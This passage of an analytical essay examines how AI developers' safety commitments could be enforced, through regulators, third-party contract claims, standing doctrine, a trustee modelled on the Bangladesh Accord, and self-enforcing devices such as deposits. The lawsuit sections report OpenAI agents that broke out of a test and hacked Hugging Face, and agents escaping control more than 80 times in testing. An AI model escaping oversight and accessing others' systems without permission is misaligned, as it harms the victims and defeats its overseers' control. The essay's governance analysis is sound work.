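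The task force adopted its charter on 15 October (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). That gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the task force commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers but discussed no new laws or rules. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, was to build the system for receiving the incident reports that the task force had already demanded from companies. Clayton and the national cyber director would oversee work on the White House accord.

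### Would the authority act?

When the race gain was 9, the penalty had to exceed 12 to keep all five developers to the agreement. If an authority pursues only one breach in four, the penalty has to exceed 48. The power to enforce therefore has little effect if developers expect officials not to use it.

Officials have wide discretion over whether to enforce. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review a federal agency's decision not to enforce. The state laws also concentrate enforcement power, so if California's attorney general declines to sue a developer for violating its safety framework, nobody else can recover the penalty. A private claimant might be slow or self-interested, but several private claimants are less likely than one official to all decline to sue.

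A shortage of staff can prevent enforcement just as unwillingness can. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposal under which a federal centre would have to evaluate each model before release. The centre couldn't block a model, and a developer could release it if the evaluation ran past a deadline, so the requirement's effectiveness would depend on the centre's capacity to finish on time. But the institute thought that, with about five frontier developers, government evaluators could be faster and more independent than a new private evaluation industry.

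Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees, is more likely when those companies help to write the rules. Karpf argued that Amodei's essays were a reason to stop entrusting him with so much power. Amodei has acknowledged that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, and he expected the charge that strict rules would lock in its dominance, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Among his proposals, expensive audits fit that charge better than a waiting period does, because audits burden small rivals more, while a waiting period falls first on whoever has the strongest model. Critics of Anthropic's bill also made the company promise a revision within days, which suggests that a company can't simply dictate the rules.

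A new government can undo its predecessor's work. In October 2023 President Biden ordered officials to require reports from developers training the most powerful models. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. That December, the FTC set aside its own 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service, citing Trump's AI policy. Neither change needed a vote in Congress. Laws are harder to repeal, which is a good reason to prefer them to directives.

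Legislation has largely stalled in Congress under the Republicans, but Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). They could still face a hostile White House, and Amodei's latest proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*). Until Congress acts, having several authorities offers some protection, because California or the EU can pursue a company that Washington leaves alone. A federal law that overrode the states would remove part of that protection, so it would need to put something stronger in its place.

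### Developers in other countries

An authority can usually control what a foreign company sells in its market, but has much less control over what the company builds at home. In January 2025, for example, Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek how it handled Italians' personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, and the authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. A year later Italy's competition authority closed a separate inquiry after DeepSeek made binding commitments to warn users more clearly that its answers could be false. A foreign developer may therefore accept rules about its product when it wants customers.

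Neither Italian case affected how DeepSeek trained its models. The EU's AI Act reaches further, because it covers any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. But a withdrawal order can't retrieve published weights that people have already downloaded, and the AI Office has little to withdraw if the developer never offers the model in Europe.

The limits of national jurisdiction matter most for slowing development. A law could make every American developer wait 90 days, but a Chinese developer could use that time to catch up, and no American judge could make it wait. The United States can restrict Chinese developers' supply of advanced chips, and Amodei wants it to keep doing so. Those restrictions may slow a foreign developer, but they don't require it to be careful.

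To impose such a duty, American officials would need the cooperation of the developer's own government. The White House took a small step in that direction when it set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei welcomed. The two governments can use it to warn each other, but not to make each other's companies stop.

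## The view that outsiders should be able to claim

The fourth view is that the people whom a safety commitment protects should have their own claim to compliance, because the commitment exists mainly for their sake and others may not enforce it. An authority can decide not to use its power to enforce the commitment, and developers that made it to one another can forgive a breach or cancel the agreement when it no longer suits them.

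Developers would find it harder to cancel their agreement if an outsider had a right to performance and refused to give it up. Additional claimants also make a breach riskier. In the five-developer example, the penalty had to exceed 48 to keep everyone to the agreement when an authority pursued only one breach in four. If an outside group also independently pursued half of all breaches, a developer that broke the agreement would escape both only 37.5% of the time, and any penalty above 19.2 would be enough.

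### When a contract gives rights to an outsider

Under American law, an outsider who would gain from a contract can enforce it only if they are an *intended* beneficiary rather than an *incidental* one. Section 302 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts sets two conditions for being an intended beneficiary. First, giving the outsider a right to performance must be appropriate to carry out the parties' intention. Second, either the performance must pay a debt that the recipient of the promise owes to the outsider, or the circumstances must show that the recipient wanted the outsider to have the benefit. Suppose a landowner hires a builder to put up an expensive building that would make the neighbour's land more valuable. The neighbour is an incidental beneficiary and can't sue if the builder walks away.

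California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has its own version of the test. In *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), the state's Supreme Court held that benefiting the outsider must be a motivating purpose of the contract, not just something the parties knew would happen. A claim by the outsider must also fit the parties' objectives and reasonable expectations. The court rejected an employee's contract claim against the payroll company that her employer had hired.

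The public would fail this test under the White House accord, because the companies didn't exchange promises and there is probably no contract to enforce. A binding agreement to pause training would give the public a better basis for a claim. The public could argue that its safety was the purpose of the agreement, although the developers might reply that they were protecting themselves from a disaster that would shut the industry down. The public would have more trouble showing that five companies expected to answer to hundreds of millions of possible claimants.

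A smaller group of outsiders would have a better chance of being able to claim. If developers promised one another to warn any organisation that their agents had hacked, the hacked organisations would be easy to identify, and the promise would clearly be for their benefit. It wouldn't have to name them in advance.

The parties to a contract can prevent outsiders from enforcing it. Many commercial contracts include a term to this effect, and courts generally respect it. Even when outsiders have rights, the parties can usually change or cancel the promise until the outsiders have relied on it, sued over it or accepted it at a party's request. An agreement meant to stop developers from excusing each other's breaches would have to rule out such changes.

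Employees of Walmart's suppliers in Bangladesh, China and other countries tried to enforce Walmart's code of conduct in this way, suing over labour standards that the company had written into its supply contracts. In *Doe v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2009), a federal appeals court held that Walmart had reserved the right to inspect factories but had not promised to inspect them, which left the workers with no promise to enforce. Three authors included a third-party claim, though not over safety, in a 2025 class action against OpenAI and Microsoft that is mainly about copyright, according to Mishcon de Reya, a law firm that tracks such cases.

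### Promises made to a government

Courts are stricter when the promise was made to a government, since almost everything a government buys is meant to benefit the public. In *H.R. Moch v. Rensselaer Water* (1928), a company had agreed to supply water to a city's fire hydrants, and a warehouse burned down, allegedly because the company hadn't supplied enough. New York's highest court wouldn't let the owner sue, partly because the company would then have been answerable to everyone in the city. Under section 313 of the Restatement, a company that contracts with a government to serve the public doesn't ordinarily owe members of the public damages for the consequences of its failure, unless the contract provides for them.

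*Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011) is a more recent obstacle. Drug companies had agreed with the federal government to limit what they charged certain clinics, and a county that ran some of the clinics claimed that the companies had overcharged it. The Supreme Court rejected the claim, even though the clinics plainly benefited from the agreements, because Congress had given a federal agency the job of enforcing the price limits and private suits would have interfered with that job. A court could reject an outsider's claim under a safety agreement between OpenAI and the White House for much the same reason.

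### A small risk to everyone

Outsiders who want to sue in federal court must also satisfy the Constitution, which limits those courts to real disputes. The Supreme Court set out three requirements in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992).

| Requirement | What the claimant must show | Difficulty with a broken safety commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | Concrete harm to the claimant that has happened or is imminent | No disaster has happened, and most people face the same risk |
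| Causation | A link between the harm and the defendant's conduct | Other developers' models add to the same risk |
| Redress | A court order would probably help | If several developers are in breach, an order against one may restore nothing |

A harm shared by many people can still support a claim. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court let a state sue over climate change, although being a state counted in its favour. The low probability of the harm is a bigger problem. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists. Only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses could claim damages, because for the rest the harm was a risk that hadn't materialised. The court accepted that a risk could justify an order to prevent harm, but only if the harm was substantial and imminent enough.

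Courts have let people sue over some small risks. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), an environmental group challenged a rule that gave each person a lifetime risk of about 1 in 200,000 of developing skin cancer. The group had nearly half a million members, so two to four of them could be expected to develop it because of the rule, and an appeals court let the group sue.

That reasoning doesn't carry over well to AI catastrophes. People develop cancer more or less independently, so with half a million members it was about 92% likely that at least one would be harmed. Suppose a developer's breach creates a 1 in 200,000 chance of a disaster that kills everyone. Each member's risk and the expected number of deaths in the group are the same as before, but the chance that at least one member is harmed is only 1 in 200,000. An organisation therefore gains nothing by recruiting more members, although the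 danger to society is far worse.

Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* found lawyers doubtful that anyone could sue to prevent an AI disaster before it happened. People have tried to sue over broad risks anyway. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a plaintiff described his federal suit, which included a product liability claim, and warned that AI could disrupt professional jobs in Hawaii and misuse the islands' culture. State courts are more promising for such claims because they don't have to follow federal standing requirements.

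### The Hugging Face lawsuit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in a California state court on 29 September 2026, the day of the White House accord. The case concerns the agents that broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. LASST and the law firm Gerstein Harrow are representing LASST itself, according to Lotz (2026) in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, although Duball called the case a class action. LASST is not seeking damages. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that it wants a court order to stop OpenAI from accessing other people's computers without permission, including through its agents. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

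LASST argues that OpenAI broke California's anti-hacking law. A state law in force since January prevents the company from arguing in its defense that its AI acted autonomously. But LASST wasn't hacked, and to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law it has to show its own injury. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST relies on the "dozens of hours" that its staff diverted from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the incident.

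A federal court would probably reject that argument. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an organisation can't create standing by spending money to oppose something. But in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), California's Supreme Court let an association base standing on staff time spent protecting its existing mission, provided that the work wasn't preparation for the lawsuit. OpenAI could still argue that LASST briefs people about AI incidents anyway.

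LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group acted because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", had not. He said there were "structural reasons" for this, but Bot Mutiny didn't report them. In general, a company that depends on good relations with the big developers may prefer not to sue one of them, which supports the case for letting outsiders claim.

Seven weeks later, on 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also sued OpenAI, for creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its testing, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*. Bonta can sue without having been injured himself, and he can seek fines of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the fines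 would total only $200,000, but they could be much higher if it counted every person who was misled. Bonta had subpoenaed OpenAI before LASST sued, so the nonprofit's suit may not have prompted his.

Neither case enforces a promise between developers. LASST's claim does not depend on OpenAI having promised anything, and Bonta's is partly about what OpenAI told the public.

### Who may enforce a founding purpose?

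*Musk v. OpenAI* comes closer to enforcing a promise made for the benefit of humanity. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. He sued in 2024, alleging that it had betrayed its charitable purpose by becoming a business. OpenAI (2025) argued that he had no standing and that there was no charitable trust to enforce.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected the argument about standing in January 2026, in the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw). Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. The state's Supreme Court then extended the right to people with a "sufficient special interest", such as a charity's trustees, partly because the attorney general couldn't practically enforce every trust alone. Later courts and legal scholars included donors. The judge decided it didn't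 matter that Musk had given some of the money through intermediaries.

The judges who widened the rule in 1964 still wanted to protect charities from "harassing litigation" by the general public. Most of the people a charity was meant to help therefore can't sue over its purpose, although a donor can.

Musk lost anyway. After three weeks of testimony, the jury took two hours to find that he had missed a three-year deadline for suing, Fortune (2026) reported. The jury was advisory, but the judge accepted its finding the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had broken its founding promise. Musk said he would appeal, according to Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

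The case did make private evidence public. In 2017, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman wrote in his personal notes that if the company became a for-profit within three months of promising not to, "then it was a lie". A regulator or journalist might never have seen those notes. But the attorneys general of California and Delaware achieved more for the public. Before OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, they secured conditions including a requirement that directors put its mission ahead of shareholders' interests when making decisions about safety and security.

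### What investors could claim

Investors have better-established rights than the public. If a company lies about its safety practices, people who bought its shares can sue under Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud. They have to prove that the statement was false and important to investors, that the company knew this or was reckless, and that they relied on it and lost money when the truth came out. Section 11 of the Securities Act makes it easier for people who buy shares in a public offering to sue, because they don't need to prove that the company knew a statement in its registration documents was false. This would cover Anthropic and OpenAI if they list their shares, as both have been preparing to do.

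Such claims can be expensive. In 2010, an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine killed 29 miners. Shareholders alleged that the company had misled them about its safety record, and the case settled for $265 million.

Whether investors can sue over a statement often depends on its wording. "We take safety seriously" is usually too vague, while "An outside auditor tested this model before release" is specific enough to be proved false. Breaking a promise isn't fraud if the company meant to keep it when it made it, but the company could be liable if it then kept telling investors that it was complying. Warning investors about a risk doesn't always protect the company. In a case about a security flaw at Google, a federal appeals court held in 2021 that investors could sue over a filing that presented a risk as hypothetical when it had already happened.

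Investors who sue recover what they lost on their shares. If a developer secretly breaks a pause and wins customers, its shares may rise, and its investors will have no loss to claim until someone finds out. Any settlement then goes to people who bought shares at the wrong time, while the public that was put at risk gets nothing.

### The Bangladesh Accord

Garment workers and their unions found a way around most of these problems. On 24 April 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them making clothes for foreign brands. Inspectors from a European business scheme had visited two of the factories inside, but their job did not include checking the building's structure.

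Within weeks, dozens of competing brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a five-year contract with two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, and several Bangladeshi unions. More than 200 brands eventually joined, and it covered over 1,600 factories. Its main terms were:

- Independent engineers inspected the factories and published what they found.
- Brands had to make their suppliers carry out repairs by a deadline and stop buying from any that refused.
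- Brands had to agree prices or other terms that let the factories afford the repairs.
- Workers could refuse unsafe work, and kept their jobs and pay for up to six months if a factory closed for repairs.
- Each brand contributed to the running costs according to how much it bought, up to $500,000 a year.

This was a collective commitment in much the same sense as a shared pause. A factory that sewed for six brands could ignore a demand for fire doors from one of them, but could hardly ignore the same demand from all six.

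Brands and unions had equal numbers of seats on a steering committee, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. A complaint went to the committee first. Either side could then take it to binding arbitration, and courts in the brand's home country could enforce the award.

IndustriALL and UNI used this procedure in 2016 against two brands, whose names are still secret. The unions alleged that the brands had not made suppliers finish repairs on time or helped make the repairs affordable. The brands objected that the committee had never properly decided the complaints, so there was nothing to appeal. In September 2017, arbitrators at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague let the cases go ahead. One brand settled that December on confidential terms. The other settled in January 2018 for $2.3 million, of which $2 million went towards repairs at more than 150 factories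 and $300,000 to a union fund for workers.

The unions had signed the contract, so they didn't have to persuade anyone that they were third-party beneficiaries. They could complain if a brand didn't do what it had promised, without having to prove that a worker had been hurt or that this brand's breach had made a particular building unsafe.

The Accord had limits. The cases took more than a year to settle, and no arbitrator ruled on whether the brands had broken the agreement. The contract also had to be renewed. In 2020, under pressure from Bangladesh's government and courts, inspections passed to a local body on which factory owners have seats.

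It's also unclear how much the unions' power to sue contributed to safety. By the end of the Accord's five years, factories had fixed about 85% of the hazards found in the first inspections. Walmart and Gap refused to sign the Accord and helped set up a rival scheme that gave unions no such power. That scheme reported completing 93% of repairs. The figure is inflated because it excludes more than 170 factories the scheme had cut off, and the scheme may have done better because of the Accord. Still, brands can evidently get a lot of repairs done without giving workers a right to sue.

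### A trustee for the public

Opponents of outside claims fear that developers would face too many lawsuits. One answer is to give only one body the right to claim. Developers could sign their agreement with a safety trustee, an independent organisation that acts for the public as the unions acted for garment workers. Each developer would owe its promise to the trustee, which could inspect the company, take it to arbitration and refuse to let the developers cancel the agreement. If three of the five developers broke a pause, the trustee could pursue all three in one case.

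Legislators could also limit lawsuits the way the Clean Water Act does. It lets ordinary Americans sue a polluter, but they normally have to give 60 days' notice and can't sue if the government is already diligently pursuing the case. Legislators could add a similar provision to California's SB 53.

A second worry is that people would sue for their own advantage. Musk owns a rival developer, and OpenAI accused him of a "pattern of harassment", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. Michigan Public (2026) reported that if he had won, OpenAI and Microsoft might have had to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Musk would not have received that money, but he also wanted the court to remove Altman and dismantle the for-profit company, which would have helped his own business. A trustee should therefore have no stake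 in any developer.

The most serious objection is that companies would promise less. Gap said it would join the Accord only if the signatories weakened the part on legal liability, and a developer's lawyers would probably give similar advice. Supporters can reply, with some justification, that a promise nobody can enforce is worth less, but companies keep some unenforceable promises, and the public would lose if they stopped making them. A trustee is most useful where a developer has a lot to gain by cheating, as with a promise to slow down. For promises that a company would keep anyway, the right to sue may do more harm than good.

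Finding the right trustee would also be hard. IndustriALL had its own members, money and leaders before any brand signed, so it was free to offend the brands. No organisation represents everyone AI might harm. If the developers chose the trustee and paid its bills, it might be reluctant to sue them. The developers could instead pay several years' costs in advance and let outsiders, such as universities and consumer groups, appoint the trustee's directors.

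The developers would still have to agree to all this. In 2012, two clothing companies signed an earlier version of the Accord that would take effect only when four had joined. No others joined until Rana Plaza collapsed.

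## The view that the agreement should enforce itself

The two clothing companies that signed in 2012 owed nobody anything, because their agreement needed four members before it took effect. That term kept them from having to pay for safety by themselves. The fifth view is that developers should build a whole agreement out of such terms, so that keeping the promise is each party's best choice. Nobody would then need standing to enforce it, and it wouldn't matter if rivals were timid, the regulator was short of staff or the public couldn't prove an injury. Such an agreement could also work between developers in countries that wouldn't enforce each other's court judgments.

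Economists have designed several terms of this kind. Minimum-participation clauses and refunds make it safe to join, and deposits make cheating expensive. An agreement may need both kinds of term, because a developer with a good reason to sign can have an equally good reason to break its promise.

### Minimum-participation clauses

Under a minimum-participation clause, an agreement binds no one until enough parties have joined. Suppose the five developers draft an agreement to pause training that takes effect when four have signed. As before, each developer gains 10 if at least four comply, and complying lowers a developer's payoff by 3. A developer that sees three signatures knows that its own would bring the agreement into force. It gets 7 if it signs, whereas if it refuses, everyone keeps training and it gets nothing.

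A developer would sign even with a race gain of 9, which made every developer cheat in the earlier example. A developer gains from racing only while others hold back, and if the agreement never takes effect, nobody holds back. The clause can deter open withdrawal in the same way. If the agreement lapses when membership falls below four, a developer that leaves frees its rivals from their commitments the same day, so it gains nothing.

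However, the clause doesn't stop a developer from signing and then cheating in secret, which would still bring it 9 instead of 7. The clause also leaves one developer free to stay out. Once four have signed, the fifth gets 10 by staying out, or 19 with the race gain, compared with 7 if it joins. Each developer would like to be the one that stays out, and if they all wait for the others to sign, nobody does.

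The Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries have phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, dealt with both participation and outsiders. It was to take effect on 1 January 1989, provided that at least 11 countries or regional organisations had ratified it and that they accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's estimated consumption of those chemicals in 1986. Small users alone therefore couldn't bring it into force. An AI agreement could similarly take effect only once its members controlled a certain share of the most advanced chips, since four companies' signatures would achieve little if those companies had few of the chips.

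Once the protocol was in force, its members had to stop buying the chemicals from countries outside it. They later stopped importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators. Members could make an exception for an outsider that was complying anyway. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Barrett argued that these trade measures changed countries' incentives. A country did better outside the protocol when few of its trading partners belonged, but better inside once most of them had joined. The minimum-participation clause helped ensure that the protocol began with enough members for the trade measures to hurt countries outside it. By 2009, every member of the United Nations had joined.

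In the five-developer example, the fifth developer would join only if exclusion made it lose more than 3, or more than 12 if it had a race gain of 9. Governments could impose such a loss by restricting the sale of its products, as the protocol's members did with refrigerators.

The protocol is weaker evidence for self-enforcement than it looks, because some countries had little reason to cheat. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the United States would gain about $1.3 trillion by cutting its own use, at a cost of about $21 billion, even if no other country made cuts, so the threshold for the United States was effectively one.

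Barrett was less hopeful about agreements in general. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), he called an agreement self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In his model, where harm grows gradually with pollution, such agreements either attract few members or achieve little more than countries would have done separately. In the five-developer example, an agreement among exactly four is self-enforcing when there is no race gain. With a race gain of 9, it is self-enforcing only if the others notice a departure and respond at once.

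### Assurance contracts and refunds

An assurance contract is a pledge to contribute that takes effect only if enough others pledge. Crowdfunding sites use one when they return everyone's money if a project misses its target. In *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (1998), the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed that a sponsor also pay a bonus to everyone who had pledged if too few people did, so that people would gain by pledging even when the project failed.

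The table shows one developer's payoffs when there is no gain from racing and the benefit requires four developers to comply. With a refund, the pledges bind only if at least four developers make them.

| Other developers pledging | Stay out | Pledge, no refund | Pledge with refund | Pledge with refund and a bonus of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 10 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

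The refund removes the risk of complying for nothing. Suppose each developer pledges with probability p. Pledging gains 7 when exactly three others pledge and loses 3 when all four do, so a developer is indifferent when:

7 × 4p³(1 − p) = 3p⁴

The solution is p = 28/31, or about 0.90. At least four developers then pledge about 92% of the time, barely more than the 91% possible without a refund. The refund helps much more when trust is low. Without it, compliance collapsed if developers thought each rival was less than 55% likely to comply. With it, pledging is the better choice at any probability above zero and below 0.90, so even a group that starts with little trust can gradually reach 0.90.

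If nobody else pledges, a developer promised a refund neither gains nor loses by pledging, so all five might still do nothing. Tabarrok's bonus removes that possibility, because a lone pledger would receive 1. The sponsor would owe at most 3, and would pay nothing if the contract succeeded. But the sponsor would need enough money to offer a bonus that a large company would care about, and a developer that expected the contract to fail might pledge just to collect it.

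Neither the refund nor the bonus changes the last row. A developer that expects the other four to pledge still gets 10 by staying out and only 7 by joining.

Requiring all five pledges removes this temptation. A developer that stays out prevents the contract from taking effect and gains nothing, so pledging with a refund can never leave it worse off. Adding a bonus makes pledging the better choice whatever the others do.

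But requiring unanimity gives each developer a veto. If each has a 10% chance of refusing for its own reasons, the chance of getting at least four pledges is about 92%, but the chance of getting all five is only 59%. The last to sign could also demand payment, since the other four stand to gain 28 in total. They could respond by signing a new contract that needs only four, which would still give each of them 7. If the fifth developer foresees this, it may refuse to sign, hoping to free-ride on the others. The case for requiring unanimity is therefore strongest when all five are needed to produce the benefit.

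The developers could instead share the burden through payments. If four complied and the fifth paid them 0.6 each, every developer would end up with 7.6. In *Provision of Public Goods* (1989), Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman showed why this could work. In their model, people choose how much to give towards a good and get their money back if the total is too small. When the total exactly covers the cost, every contributor is pivotal, because the good is lost if any of them gives less. Bagnoli and Lipman proved that under a fairly demanding test of rational play, the group always provides the good if it is worth its cost. However, their model assumes that everyone knows how much the good is worth to everyone else. In practice, a developer that wanted to pay less could claim to worry little about safety.

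### Why nobody can refund a lost lead

If developer A stops training for three months while it waits for others to join, it can't get that time back the way a crowdfunding backer can get a $50 refund. Its rivals may have won its customers by then, and a later payment would not restore its position. The rivals could compensate it in kind only by pausing for three months themselves, which they have just declined to do. A company also can't take back plans it has shown to a competitor.

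Developers can avoid part of this problem by collecting pledges before anyone stops. They could agree, for example, that if four had signed by 1 March, all four would pause on 1 April. If fewer signed, nobody would have paused, so nobody would need compensation.

They would still be exposed after the pause began. If A cheated throughout a nine-month pause and nobody found out until the end, each of the others would have lost the full 3 for nothing. Renewing the pause each month would limit the loss. If the loss built up evenly over the nine months and the others discovered the breach after one month, each would have lost about 0.33.

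### Deposits that developers lose if they cheat

A deposit can deter a secret breach, which a refund can't. Each developer hands over a sum D when it signs and loses it if someone finds that it broke the agreement. A developer that cheats saves the cost of complying, c, and receives the race gain, r, but may lose some of the safety benefit. If q is the chance that it gets caught, cheating doesn't pay as long as:

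D > (c + r − benefit lost by cheating) ÷ q

With a race gain of 9, a developer gained 12 by cheating when all five complied, but only 2 when exactly four did. If half of all breaches are detected, the deposit must therefore exceed 24 to keep all five complying, but only 4 to keep exactly four complying. The smaller deposit works only while the developers trust one another to comply. A developer that expected two of the other three to cheat would again gain 12 by cheating too.

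*Preplay Losing Contracts* (Fligler, 2026) analyses a similar device. In one example, two suspects each face a year in prison if neither confesses and five years if both do. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves ten years. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does. They then sign a contract that adds six years to the sentence of anyone who confesses. Each now does better by staying silent, so neither serves the extra years.

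Fligler proves that the same method works for any number of players if the loss is slightly larger than the most a player could gain by defecting, whatever the others do. In the five-developer example, that means a loss above 12. In the prisoner's dilemmas that Fligler studies, no group can gain by defecting together, even if its members share the proceeds. If the contract binds only when everyone signs it, signing is a dominant strategy, meaning a player can't do better by refusing.

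The player who defects destroys the money or gives up the benefit, and the other players receive nothing. This is an advantage for rival developers, because if A's deposit went to B, B would profit from accusing A.

How well a deposit works depends on the evidence used to decide whether a developer forfeits it. In Fligler's basic contract, a player who defects always suffers the loss. Real developers might escape detection, and an honest one might lose its deposit by mistake. If q is the chance that a breach is detected and f is the chance that a complier is wrongly found in breach, the deposit must exceed the largest possible gain from defecting, 12, divided by q − f instead of q. With half of breaches detected and a 10% chance of a false finding, the deposit must exceed 30. A complier then expects to lose 3 through mistakes, which cuts its payoff from 7 to 4. If the chance of a false finding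 rises to 25%, the deposit must exceed 48, and no developer would want to sign because the expected loss of 12 is greater than the payoff of 7.

The deposits might also be too large to set aside. If one unit in the example were worth $1 billion, a deposit of 24 units would tie up $24 billion of each company's money.

### Voluntary commitments in an evolutionary model

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models what happens when developers choose whether they can be punished. Pairs of players race for a large prize. Playing safe is slower and costs more, while playing unsafe risks a disaster that wipes out the player's winnings. Players copy those who do better, so successful strategies spread through a population of 100.

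Before racing, each player may offer to commit to safety, and the commitment stands only if both agree. If a player commits and then races unsafely, the other player or an outside institution can punish them by slowing them down. Players who refuse to commit aren't punished, but if either refuses, many of those who were willing to commit race unsafely too. Refusing therefore doesn't let a player free-ride on the other's safety, much as refusing to sign gave no advantage in the race under a minimum-participation clause.

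When unsafe players move one and a half times as fast as safe ones, the players as a group prefer safety but end up racing unsafely if the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. In that range, the option to commit reduced unsafe racing, especially when punishment slowed the cheat a lot and the punisher only a little. When punishment slowed both equally, some players who committed and then cheated survived. Weaker penalties also produced less safety when an institution did the punishing.

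At lower levels of risk, the players did better by racing unsafely. Punishing everyone who took risks made them too cautious in these cases, but voluntary commitments let them opt out. Han and colleagues count this as a benefit to society. That conclusion is hard to apply to AI catastrophes, because a disaster in the model wipes out only the racers' winnings and harms nobody else.

The model also has only two players in each race, so no third developer can ruin a commitment between the other two. The players still need enforcement, because someone has to notice that a player has cheated and slow it down. One of the strategies is to keep the promise but leave the punishing to others.

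### A pledge for staff and a treaty for states

A May 2026 proposal describes an assurance contract for people who work at AI companies. Researchers would promise to stop advancing AI models for some number of months if enough of their peers at all the frontier developers did the same. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work but do only safety research. The idea came partly from biologists who agreed to stop work towards "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules.

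The plan begins with a survey to find out what conditions researchers would accept. A website would then publish the number of pledges at each company without naming the companies, so that people could see the trigger approaching and prepare for it. Even if the pledge never took effect, the public might learn how many researchers were willing to make a sacrifice.

The condition protects a researcher from walking out alone, but employers might still dismiss those who walk out together, and some foreign staff in the United States would have 60 days to find a new visa sponsor. The organisers would also have to verify pledgers' employment at these companies without exposing their identities, and the proposal offers no risk-free way to do it. Because the totals are anonymous, a researcher at OpenAI couldn't tell whether enough people at Google had pledged. The pledge also sets no penalty for someone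 who quietly keeps working once the walkout begins.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty between states, triggered by danger rather than by the number of members. National AI safety institutes would set a threshold for the computing power used in training and audit every model above it. If they found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the states would have to make sure its developer paused.

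Scholefield and colleagues think the treaty would need both the United States and China to be effective. They consider trade and a share in AI's benefits the most promising ways to attract members. Under one scheme they review, states would restrict trade in AI products with countries that didn't meet international standards, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in chemicals. Such measures could make joining worthwhile, but the treaty would not enforce itself, because the institutes would decide whether a model was too dangerous and each state would be responsible for stopping its own developers.

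### Company rules that depend on rivals

The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already contain terms that depend on what other developers do. Some are starting conditions, which create a duty when rivals act safely, and others are escape clauses, which end or weaken a duty when rivals don't.

| Developer | What has to happen | Effect on its duty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All competitors with highly capable models can show that catastrophic risk is contained | Starts: it must match their safety, and delay its own models until it can |
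| Anthropic | One competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could match | Starts: it must make a significant effort to catch up, but need not delay |
| Anthropic | It no longer believes that it has a significant lead | Ends: its duty to delay as the leader lapses |
| OpenAI | A rival develops or releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Weakens: it may lower its own safeguards, within limits |
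| Google | Similar models have weaker or equal security | Weakens: it may accept its own level of security as adequate |

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in July 2026, has the clearest starting condition. If every competitor that has or will soon have a highly capable model can make a strong case for its safety, Anthropic promises to "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors". The duty doesn't start if even one of those competitors can't make that case. This condition makes sense for a weakest-link benefit, but it is too strict for a benefit that needs only four out of five developers.

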